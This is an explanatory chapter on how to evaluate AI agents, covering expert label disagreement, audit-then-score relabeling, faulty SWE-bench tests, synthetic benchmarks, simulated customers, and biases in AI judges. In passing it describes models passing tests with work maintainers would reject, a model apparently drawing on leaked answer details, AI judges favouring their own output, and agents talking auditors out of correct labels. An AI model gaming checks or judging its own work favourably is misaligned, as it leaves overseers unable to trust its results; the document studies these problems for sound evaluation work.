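Two analysts who are each right on 90% of cases, again with independent errors, will agree on 82% of them. They are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The adjudicator gets the remaining 18%. The final labels are 99% correct if she decides all of those cases correctly, and 97.2% correct if she decides only 90% of them correctly. Labeling 1,000 cases this way takes 2,000 verdicts and 180 adjudications, more than double the work of using one analyst.

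The 1% figure for shared errors is optimistic. If both analysts read the same incomplete log, they will tend to miss the same intruder, and because their verdicts agree, the adjudicator will never see the case. Double labeling is therefore better at catching slips than errors caused by missing evidence.

Krippendorff's alpha summarizes how well the analysts agree by comparing their disagreement with what chance would produce:

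alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Suppose two analysts label 100 alerts. They agree that 12 are malicious and 78 are harmless, and they disagree on the other 10, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. Their 200 labels consist of 34 "malicious" and 166 "harmless". Two labels drawn at random from these would differ with a probability of 2 × 34 × 166 / (200 × 199), or about 0.284. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.284, or about 0.65.

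With more than two analysts, the calculation compares every pair of labels on the same case and leaves out any case with only one label. Where verdicts have an order, such as low, medium and high severity, alpha can count low versus medium as a smaller disagreement than low versus high. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The two analysts' alpha falls just short of 0.667, although they agree on 90% of the alerts.

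### When competent experts differ

A team can't tell from a low alpha what to fix, because the analysts may have made mistakes, the instructions may be vague, or the case may allow more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rater could find several ratings correct, called rating indeterminacy.

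Most labeling forms make the rater choose one option. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three sources of variation in the labels: real differences in how people read the task, lapses of attention, and having to pick one answer when two seem reasonable.

That last effect can distort a gold set on its own. Suppose that at each of two companies, half the analysts think only "harmless" fits a certain alert, while the other half think "harmless" and "suspicious" both fit, but the form allows only one answer. At the first company, 80% of the analysts who accept both labels pick "harmless", so 90% of all labels are "harmless". The second company has a more cautious culture, and 80% of the same group pick "suspicious", so only 60% of all labels are "harmless". The analysts hold the same views at both companies, but an agent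 that reports "suspicious" will look much worse at the first.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. Another fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers fit. The way raters are asked to answer affects which AI judge a team chooses. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models, judges chosen with single-answer labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. That was the largest gap, so it shouldn't be read as typical.

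The experiment in the earlier version was about whether online comments were toxic, a question on which reasonable people can differ without either being wrong. Some questions in an investigation have only one right answer, such as whether the employee or someone else signed in from a particular laptop, even if a response set includes both. Others, such as whether a penetration test counts as a "benign positive" or whether thin evidence justifies waking a manager, depend on definitions and tolerance for risk.

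A team can find out why verdicts differ by changing one thing at a time. If the same analyst reverses her own verdict a month later on the same evidence, she probably made a mistake one of those times. If two analysts agree once they have a clearer definition, the instructions were vague. If they agree after someone recovers a missing log, they lacked evidence. If they still differ with the same clear definition and the same evidence, they have a real difference of judgment, which a majority vote would hide. The team can then accept either verdict from the agent, or leave the case out of the accuracy score and use it to check whether the agent admits uncertainty.

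### Testing the experts on planted errors

Agreement among experts does not show how often they are right, because they can share a mistake. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University measured accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers among those the experts had to check.

The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, education and public health, each with a first-author paper in the area. Each student wrote six research questions, received long AI-written research reports answering them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The team then sampled about 40 claims from each report, favoring claims that were important to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The students decided whether the scientific literature supported each claim.

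About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The final test set had 143 of them, and the team had planted an error in 120. In one, the team swapped two cited papers, so each got credit for the other's finding. In another, it changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one in every 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300. The remaining 23 claims were sound, narrow and backed by a citation. The students knew the batch contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to earn their full pay.

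They got 60.8% right, or 87 of 143.

That 39% error rate is alarming, but it can't be applied directly to ordinary expert labels, because planted errors made up 84% of the hidden tests. Someone who rejected every claim unread would have scored 84%. The students were evidently too trusting. Only 23 of the claims were sound, so at least 33 of their 56 mistakes must have been planted errors that they accepted. In the rest of the test set, only 27% of the claims had a final label of unsupported. To see how much this difference matters, suppose the students correctly accepted 95% of sound claims. They would then have caught about 54% of the planted errors, and at those rates they would be right on about 84% of ordinary claims. This estimate depends on the assumed 95% and on natural errors being as hard to spot as planted ones.

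Huang and colleagues had reasons for not simply adding a second reader. In a pilot, a specialist in one branch of language-model research worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about a neighboring branch. Second readers slightly outside their field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Readers' attention also faded over long sessions, and a single hard claim could take hours to check.

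### Letting the model challenge the label

Instead, the team let AI agents dispute the labels, using a procedure it calls audit-then-score. It has four steps:

1. An agent, the challenger, checks every claim in the test set.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and a written explanation.
3. An auditor compares that explanation with the one on file and changes the label if the challenger has the stronger case.
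4. The team saves the revised labels as a new version and scores the challenger against them.

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains why an audit might help. An expert who starts from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two written cases.

The same students acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger agent each time. Their accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%. Huang and colleagues also tracked how the agent's verdicts affected the students' decisions. Their percentages match the first round of auditing and convert to these counts:

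| Student at first | Agent | Student after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

A correct agent persuaded the students to fix 32 of 40 mistakes, but a mistaken one talked them out of a correct answer on 4 of 23 claims. Overall, the agents' influence helped more than it hurt, though the four new errors matter. A later section covers how AI verdicts sway the people who see them.

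Auditing also took less expert time than the first labeling. On the test set, the number of claims needing expert work fell from 621 to 361, then to 247, and then to 182. The initial labels took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audits together took the rest. Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours.

### Does this repair the labels or let AI into them?

It does some of both. The evidence for repair comes from the planted errors, because the researchers knew those answers without asking an agent. If the students had only learned to defer to the AI, their accuracy in the first audit would have matched the agent's, at about 73%, but it was 80.4%.

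But some of the gain may have come from something other than the agents. The students looked at the same claims up to four times, and Huang and colleagues describe no control group that took a second look without an agent. Some students might have found their own mistakes. They may also have become generally more suspicious, which would raise their score on a hidden set full of errors even if they began to reject sound claims. A single accuracy figure for the whole set can't separate these explanations.

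The audit corrected none of the verdicts on the 16 claims that both the student and the agent got wrong. Audit-then-score sends only disagreements to the auditor, so nobody reviews an error that the expert and the agent share. If later agents make the same error, it will survive every round and look better confirmed each time.

The agents also influenced the labels later used to rank them. Huang and colleagues built their own checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, and used it as the challenger in the second and third audits. The students accepted some of its arguments, so the revised labels may favor its way of reading evidence. It scored 83.4% against those labels, ahead of 69.1% for the best rival research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. No rival beat it on the hidden tests either, which suggests that the lead is real, though its size is less certain.

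A comparison on older datasets suggests how often an agent's objections hold up. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the recorded label on 29 of 188 claims. For 12 of these, the researchers judged that the evidence on file didn't support the label. Experts then compared the two explanations for the other 17 without knowing which came from the agent. They couldn't resolve seven, and they favored the agent on four of the remaining ten. On ExpertQA, where the original labels had no written reasons for each claim, experts backed the agent on 28 of 30 disputed claims. But these experts could use language models while deciding, so AI may have influenced both sides of that comparison.

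Huang and colleagues estimate from the SciFact results that the agent's true accuracy there is 94.7%, not 84.6%. A review like this can raise an agent's score but can't lower it, because it never examines the cases where the agent and the label agree. An unbiased estimate would also require reviewing a random sample of those cases.

Huang and colleagues plan to reduce human involvement in future updates by using mainly AI auditors. Experts will step in periodically and whenever the changes exceed 5% of the verdicts, and the team will keep using hidden tests to monitor accuracy. These safeguards are sensible, but the tests can catch only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The team also tried requiring a human auditor and an AI auditor to agree before any change. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second round but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, so the stricter rule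 brought no clear benefit.

Security teams would face two further obstacles. The logs behind a closed ticket may be gone by the time an auditor checks the agent's argument, whereas scientific papers stay available. The procedure also compares two explanations, so if the analyst wrote only "benign", the agent's detailed paragraph will look stronger even when she had phoned the employee and was right. A team that wants to let an agent challenge its old tickets therefore needs saved evidence and detailed notes, and should have someone reinvestigate the case when the notes lack detail.

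### Tests that three experts had approved

Careful screening doesn't guarantee a sound answer key either. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model sees a description of a fault and must change the code to fix it, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three judging each one independently, and keeping those that seemed fair.

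OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines the 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required the solution to be written in one specific way. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

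The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. Of the 138 problems audited, 59.4% is about 82, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 in this study. Some of those could have tests so lenient that they pass faulty code. An audit of failures has little chance of finding such tests, just as a review of disputed labels can't find shared mistakes.

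Flaws in even 16% of the problems matter a great deal when scores are near the top of the scale. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best published result at the time was 80.9%. Some models had also been exposed to the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the project's release notes about a setting that the problem description never required. When the answer key is faulty, an unexpectedly high score can mean that the model has been exposed to the key.

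OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems too. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the examples it published are specific enough for others to check. Computer tests are much easier to audit than tickets, because anyone can rerun them. If three independent reviewers missed this many faults, a ticket closed by one hurried analyst deserves less trust.

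### A 98% score against a company's own analysts

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells an agent that sorts alerts into real threats and false alarms. In *Inside CrowdStrike's Science-Backed Approach to Building Expert SOC Agents*, CrowdStrike (2025) claims "over 98% decision accuracy" for the agent. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of the agent's decisions that match those of Falcon Complete, the company's own team of analysts.

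The figure measures agreement, so what it implies about the agent's accuracy depends on how often the analysts are right. If the agent and the analysts agree on 98% of alerts, their accuracy can differ by at most two percentage points. The agent is excellent if the analysts are right 99% of the time, but if they are right 90% of the time, its accuracy is between 88% and 92%. The post doesn't estimate the analysts' accuracy, and it describes human triage as inconsistent because of alert fatigue and differences in experience and training. CrowdStrike may well think its own team does better than most, but the footnote gives no evidence of that.

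The agent also isn't independent of the people who grade it. CrowdStrike trains it on the analysts' decisions, and the same team reviews its outputs in daily work. If the analysts behind the 98% saw the agent's verdicts before reaching their own, some of the agreement would come from the agent's influence on them. The post doesn't specify whether they judged the test cases blind, or whether those cases were kept out of training. It also omits the number of alerts and the share of attacks missed. That share matters because an agent can reach 98% agreement while missing 30% of the attacks, as in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts.

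None of this makes the claim false. Matching experienced analysts on real alerts is worthwhile, and CrowdStrike at least discloses in the footnote what it measured. A buyer could ask the company to have outside experts investigate a random sample of alerts from scratch, including some on which the agent and the analysts agreed.

### Grading the reasoning instead

Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta before co-founding a startup, thinks security teams should rely less on verdicts. According to a conference website's summary of his *The Hard Part Isn't Building the Agent* (2026), he argues that the ground truth in security is too noisy for the usual measures, precision (the share of an agent's alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks it catches). He would assess an agent the way one assesses a human security engineer, by the quality of its reasoning.

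A review on the same page, labeled as AI-written, estimates that 1% to 3% of the labels are wrong. If 2% are wrong, a flawless agent scores 98%, and nobody can tell whether another agent that scores 97.5% is worse or has only caught different mistakes in the answer key. When the data contains few attacks, the same error rate can greatly lower measured precision or recall, as it did for the flawless agent with 20 apparent false alarms.

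In the abstract of another 2026 talk, *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense*, Saxe argues that teams should measure how these agents behave in real use. Teams could test a change to a malware classifier, which sorts files into harmful and harmless, on a fixed set of labeled files. He argues that this approach doesn't carry over to an agent that spends an hour investigating one exposure across a large company.

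For the São Paulo alert, a grader following Saxe's advice might ask whether the agent looked up the address, compared the device with the employee's usual one, and considered that an intruder could be using the VPN. She would also check whether the agent acknowledged that nobody had spoken to the employee. She can answer these questions without knowing who signed in. An agent that reached a reasonable conclusion from incomplete logs would get credit for it.

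But the checklist is also an expert judgment, and experts can disagree about it or all miss the same thing. If every analyst at the company trusts VPN addresses, an agent will earn points for trusting them too, and it can get full marks even when it misses an intruder using one. Grading the path also takes time, which will tempt teams to use an AI judge instead.

Saxe's argument is most convincing for cases that nobody can settle, and weaker where a reliable answer exists or a team has the resources to establish one. The team can stage an attack itself, as Begimher and colleagues did, or have two analysts spend a day on an alert that normally gets ten minutes. A few dozen such cases are too few to measure small differences between agents, but they can show whether an agent whose reasoning looks sound still misses intruders.

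## What do synthetic tests leave out?

Synthetic tests have known answers, don't expose anyone's records and can cover rare attacks on demand. A team can also run the same case on every new version of an agent. Elastic, which sells security software, says it built its 2026 benchmark on an invented intrusion because real records from its product are noisy, sensitive and impossible to reproduce on demand.

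### A harmless file with a fixed verdict

In Elastic's scenario, a program that looks like a Bluetooth service loads a malicious file on a Windows machine. The agent can look up the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, on VirusTotal, a website that collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus products. Verdicts on real malware can change as vendors update their products, so Elastic gives the file the hash of the EICAR test file, a harmless string that antivirus products flag as malicious by design. This keeps the correct verdict the same, and Elastic doesn't have to handle real malware. In one recorded run, 65 products flagged the EICAR file and 3 didn't.

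Elastic puts 21 requests about this intrusion to more than two dozen models and keeps the agent, tools and data the same. The requests cover seven skills, with a clear, a realistic and a deliberately vague version for each. Elastic records every tool call and hides the models' names from the judge, which may be a person or another language model. Even a plausible answer gets at most 6 out of 10 if the model skipped tool calls the task required, for example by reporting a VirusTotal verdict without looking it up. The models' ranking changed from skill to skill.

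The fixed verdict also has a drawback. All 21 requests concern the same attack, so an agent that treats everything as an attack will always reach the right verdict. One request tells the agent not to escalate if the activity is harmless, but the right response is still to escalate.

The choice of file causes another problem, because antivirus products generally identify it by name as the EICAR test file. An analyst who saw that name might reasonably suspect a drill and close the alert as a benign positive, but an agent that did the same would probably lose marks. New malware may have no VirusTotal verdict, and this scenario gives little evidence of how an agent would handle such malware.

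### A 97% score with no agent involved

AiSOC is an open-source project that builds a security agent. Its *Public Eval Harness* describes tests on 200 invented incidents and reports a score of 97.0% for naming the attacker's tactic. This test uses no language model. A simple program searches each incident's description for keywords that the developers deliberately included. Another test gives response plans a perfect score because the program that writes the plans inserts the terms that the scoring program looks for. The page describes three of its four scoring programs as "tautological by design".

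AiSOC labels these results "substrate self-checks", meaning they test whether the fixed code around the agent still works, and warns readers not to take them for agent accuracy. The full run takes about 35 milliseconds, so developers can repeat it with every code change and find out at once if someone has broken a template. The page has separate tables for the live agent's speed and cost, which the project leaves blank until it has figures from real runs. Without the labels, a buyer who read "97% on 200 incidents" would almost certainly think it described the agent.

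The developers also rewrite the descriptions with synonyms and disguised spellings, as an attacker might. The keyword program catches about 95% of the original incidents, and the developers expect heavy rewriting to cut that by about 50 percentage points. The attacks are the same, but the rewritten descriptions use words the authors didn't anticipate.

### Tidy evidence

Invented cases usually contain too little irrelevant material. AiSOC's 200 incidents come with 361 log events, fewer than two per incident, while an analyst may have to search thousands of log lines to find the two that matter. Datadog's agent passed fewer tests once the company added unrelated signals to its snapshots.

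In a second Elastic test, each model must sort about 95 alerts into eight separate intrusions. Each intrusion takes place on its own machine, so a model could group the alerts correctly by machine name alone, although it would still have to describe each attack correctly. Real intruders often move between machines. Elastic also keeps these alerts apart from those in the Bluetooth scenario because mixing them would make both answer keys meaningless, but real alert queues aren't separated this way.

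### Faults that people think to plant

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) tested agents that trace errors in data pipelines, the chains of programs that turn raw records into reports. In its main example, a daily revenue figure is $3 million too low because an earlier step used the previous day's exchange rates. The researchers created such cases by breaking working pipelines in up to 21 ways, such as renaming a column or duplicating records. They compared these planted faults with ten incidents based on complaints from real database users.

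The two sets shared no type of fault. Almost all the real complaints were about queries that ran without error but answered the wrong question. For example, one user wanted cards that met three of four conditions, but the query required all four. Such faults are harder to plant automatically because someone has to imagine what a person meant and how a query could fail to match it. Begimher and colleagues reduced this problem in their security benchmark by starting from real incident patterns.

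The author of a synthetic test also decides how often each type of case appears, and this can affect the score more than the agent's ability does. On the planted faults, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the cause and inspected enough of the supporting evidence in 100% of cases with duplicate records, but in only 8% of cases with a renamed column. It would score about 91% on a test with nine duplicate-record cases for every renamed column, and about 17% if the proportions were reversed.

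### When a model plays the customer

Language models now write many test cases and play the people in them. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, uses a model as the customer and checks the final database record automatically. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer in the same 165 tasks.

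The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. The simulated customers also tended to supply names and order numbers upfront, so the agent less often had to work out what was missing. Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

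This comparison was well controlled because the agent and tasks stayed the same and only the customer changed. But the human participants were also acting out invented tasks. A customer who has really lost a flight might be less patient, so the gap in actual service could be larger.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers can both overestimate and underestimate an agent's success with people. The study used 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks that a GPT-4o agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had completed in all five. The agent's average success rate in simulation was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with participants in the United States. The gap was much larger at some difficulty levels. Tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation had only a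 39.0% rate with people, while tasks the agent had always failed in simulation had a 30.8% rate.

Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An agent that can complete a task one time in five will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so it may have failed a few of the "impossible" tasks through bad luck. Chance doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39%.

People also differ in ways that a single simulated customer can't represent. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI.

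Using the same model as both agent and customer did not obviously inflate the score. In a separate run of all 115 shop tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 67.8% when GPT-4o also played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing only the model that plays the customer can therefore move the agent's score by about eight points. An echo chamber remains a risk when the same model also grades the work.

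### Code that passed the tests but not the review

An automated check can mislead even when the task is real. The research organization METR studied this with SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems that OpenAI later found to have many faulty tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would accept AI-written code that passes the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into main means accepting it.) The study doesn't test synthetic cases, but it shows how far passing a fixed check can be from expert acceptance.

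METR recruited four maintainers from three software projects to review 296 AI-written changes. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people.

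The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so even work good enough for the project didn't always pass a second review. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the changes, or 33% after adjustment. Of those that passed, they would have merged about 40%, or 58% after adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes, even after the adjustment.

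Some of the rejected changes worked but had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which is more serious because the tests had passed faulty work. METR also tried a more lenient measure that counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The results were similar, so minor style complaints probably don't explain the whole gap.

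During the review, the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and METR told them that the changes had passed tests, which may have made them more lenient. They may also have recognized some of the old human changes, which would raise the baseline and lower the models' adjusted scores. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

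METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one problem. The sample was small, and OpenAI's audit found many overly narrow tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes such tests to developers writing them to confirm one particular change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If the tests reject valid work more often than METR found, the true gap between the tests and the maintainers is smaller.

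Automated checks on other kinds of work have similar problems. Kwok and colleagues wrote repair scripts that filled in blanks or deleted duplicates without diagnosing the fault. Together, the scripts restored the expected output for 51% of 53 planted faults but identified the faulty part in only 6%. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. People's judgments aren't a perfect reference either, because a customer can be satisfied without knowing that the agent entered the wrong booking.

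### Do the rankings carry over?

Few studies run the same agents on synthetic and real cases. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, found "almost no quantitative methods" for checking the quality of synthetic data used to test agents. They propose measuring the average difference in agents' success rates between synthetic and real cases, and whether the agents rank in the same order on both. But they tested these methods using three benchmarks in place of real data, so their results don't show how well synthetic tests predict performance in actual work.

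DataTrace comes closer to a direct comparison. After the first ten complaints, Kwok and colleagues expanded the real set to 40 and ran three newer models on it:

| Model | Causes found, planted faults | Causes found, real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% of 128 runs | 97.4% of 39 runs |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% of 128 runs | 5.0% of 40 runs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% of 128 runs | 0.0% of 40 runs |

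The three models ranked in the same order on the planted faults and the real cases, but their scores were very different. Based on its planted-fault score, DeepSeek's model should have solved about 17 of the 40 real cases, but it solved two. The matching order is weak evidence, since the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. An earlier comparison of three older OpenAI models also kept the same order.

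The real cases were also partly artificial. Kwok and colleagues say they placed a user's faulty query in an otherwise sound pipeline they had built, and the right answer was always the report containing that query. An agent that blamed the report every time would get a perfect score, so the 97.4% may be weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 Sol handles a pipeline where a fault could have many causes.

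In another experiment, the team planted faults in 34 larger pipelines from an existing benchmark of business data tasks. GPT-5 mini found about two of the causes and GPT-5 found none, although GPT-5 had done better on the main synthetic tests. Two cases are too few to show that the models' ranking reversed, but they are a reason not to assume that it will always stay the same.

Research on simpler systems has reached similar conclusions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares human-written and synthetic questions for systems that look up documents before answering. The two sets of questions ranked different retrieval settings moderately to highly consistently, except on a measure of whether the most useful passages come first, where the rankings were almost unrelated. The systems also scored worse on the human questions. Pham, Ha and Zhang, in *Anomaly Detection and Root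 Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), evaluated 21 conventional methods for finding the causes of software faults and warn that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance in real systems.

The evidence so far supports using synthetic tests more for narrowing down a list of agents than for predicting an agent's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. The smaller set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks, and the developers should report whether the ranking stays the same.

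## Why do AI judges pass work that experts would reject?

An AI judge can grade a written investigation that no automated test could check, but it can miss most of what is wrong with the work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a live agent that takes food and drink orders and has an AI judge built in. Human reviewers read the transcripts in three batches, and the researchers compared the problems the reviewers confirmed with those the judge had found. In one batch, the judge had found 2 of 9 recurring problems. In another, the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects, while the judge's automatic gate flagged none of the 100 rounds.

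An AI judge may pass bad work because it doesn't have the right answer, gives higher scores to text like its own, makes the same mistake as the agent, or never receives the evidence. These causes often occur together, so researchers have designed experiments to separate them.

### When the judge can't solve the case

Without an answer key, a judge has to work out whether the agent is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined how judges grade questions they would have answered wrongly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects the accounts for the first calendar year. The lease starts in April, and the company pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The correct expense is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the total cost.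 A judge that doesn't apply the accounting rule might well accept $3,000, the amount the company had paid by December.

The team added 40 math and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and the team corrected the 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned. Six language models then answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as wrong if it contained any error. The financial professionals marked the finance answers themselves. The team left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

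Five of the six models then served as judges. Each graded the answers without a reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with the experts' reference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts (kappa), separately for questions the judge had answered correctly and questions it had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Solved: no reference | Solved: experts' reference | Failed: no reference | Failed: own reference | Failed: experts' reference |
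|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance at grading questions they had failed themselves, and a reference they had written rarely helped. The experts' references raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. With those references, most of the judges graded the failed questions about as well as the solved ones, or better, so the problem was that they had lacked the answer, not simply that the failed questions were harder to grade.

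Current models would fail fewer of these questions. But a company most needs good grading on the cases its agent finds hard, and a judge of similar ability will find many of those hard too.

A wrong reference is worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with references that contained a deliberate error. A company that uses wrongly closed tickets as references could therefore make its judge worse. References that GPT-4o wrote and experts verified gave a kappa of 0.61, close to the 0.69 for references the experts wrote themselves, so experts may only need to check answers, which usually takes less time than writing them.

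*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares giving a judge the relevant knowledge with giving it a reference answer. On 500 pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity, was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the knowledge that the task required, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. A coin toss would score 0.5. The reference helps partly because a correct answer repeats it, so the judge only has to spot the match. In summaries, where many versions can be equally good, the reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. Both situations arise in an investigation, where the verdict on the São Paulo login can match a reference exactly but a good report may follow a different route from the analyst's.

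Judges don't always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference. The judges often failed to do so when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. Overruling a false reference does no harm in a trivia quiz, but an analyst's ticket often contains a fact that no model could have learned in training, such as the employee's confirmation by phone. A judge that relies on its general knowledge may disregard that confirmation and still treat the impossible journey as proof of theft.

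DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes an AI judge that gave full credit for failed searches. The company, which sells AI software, was testing systems that search documents before answering. When a system failed to find information and answered that it wasn't there, the judge gave it full credit. In one case, the reference answer listed the names of the cousins in a family tree, but the judge treated the question as unanswerable from the data. The company estimated that this fault alone distorted its results by 10% to 20%.

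### Favoring its own answers

A judge that knows the subject may still be biased toward its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), the best-known early experiment. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with ones by the other models and by people, without being told who wrote them. The team showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the summary that came first.

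The study had no human ratings of the summaries, but it could still show that at least one model was biased. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 70% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 60% of the same pairs. These shares add up to 130%, so the two models can't both be right. In the experiment, the shares for each pair of models also added up to more than 100%.

The team suspected that the models favored their own summaries because they recognized them. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the team used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize theirs, their accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose too. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

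A simpler explanation is that AI judges favor their own output without recognizing it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a 2025 catalogue of the pitfalls of AI judging, notes that models tend to give higher scores to text that resembles what they would have written, and therefore predicts that they will also favor text from other models in the same family. If that is the cause, hiding the author's name won't help much, because the judge is responding to the text.

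*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether AI judges favor their own answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. The researchers expected this gap to grow when they revealed which model had written each answer, but it shrank by about 8%. Removing the rubric (the list of grading criteria) didn't weaken the effect, and judges favored answers from related models about as much as their own. Doctors would have to determine whether a judge's ranking of its own answer or the outside judges' ranking is right.

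### Are the answers simply better?

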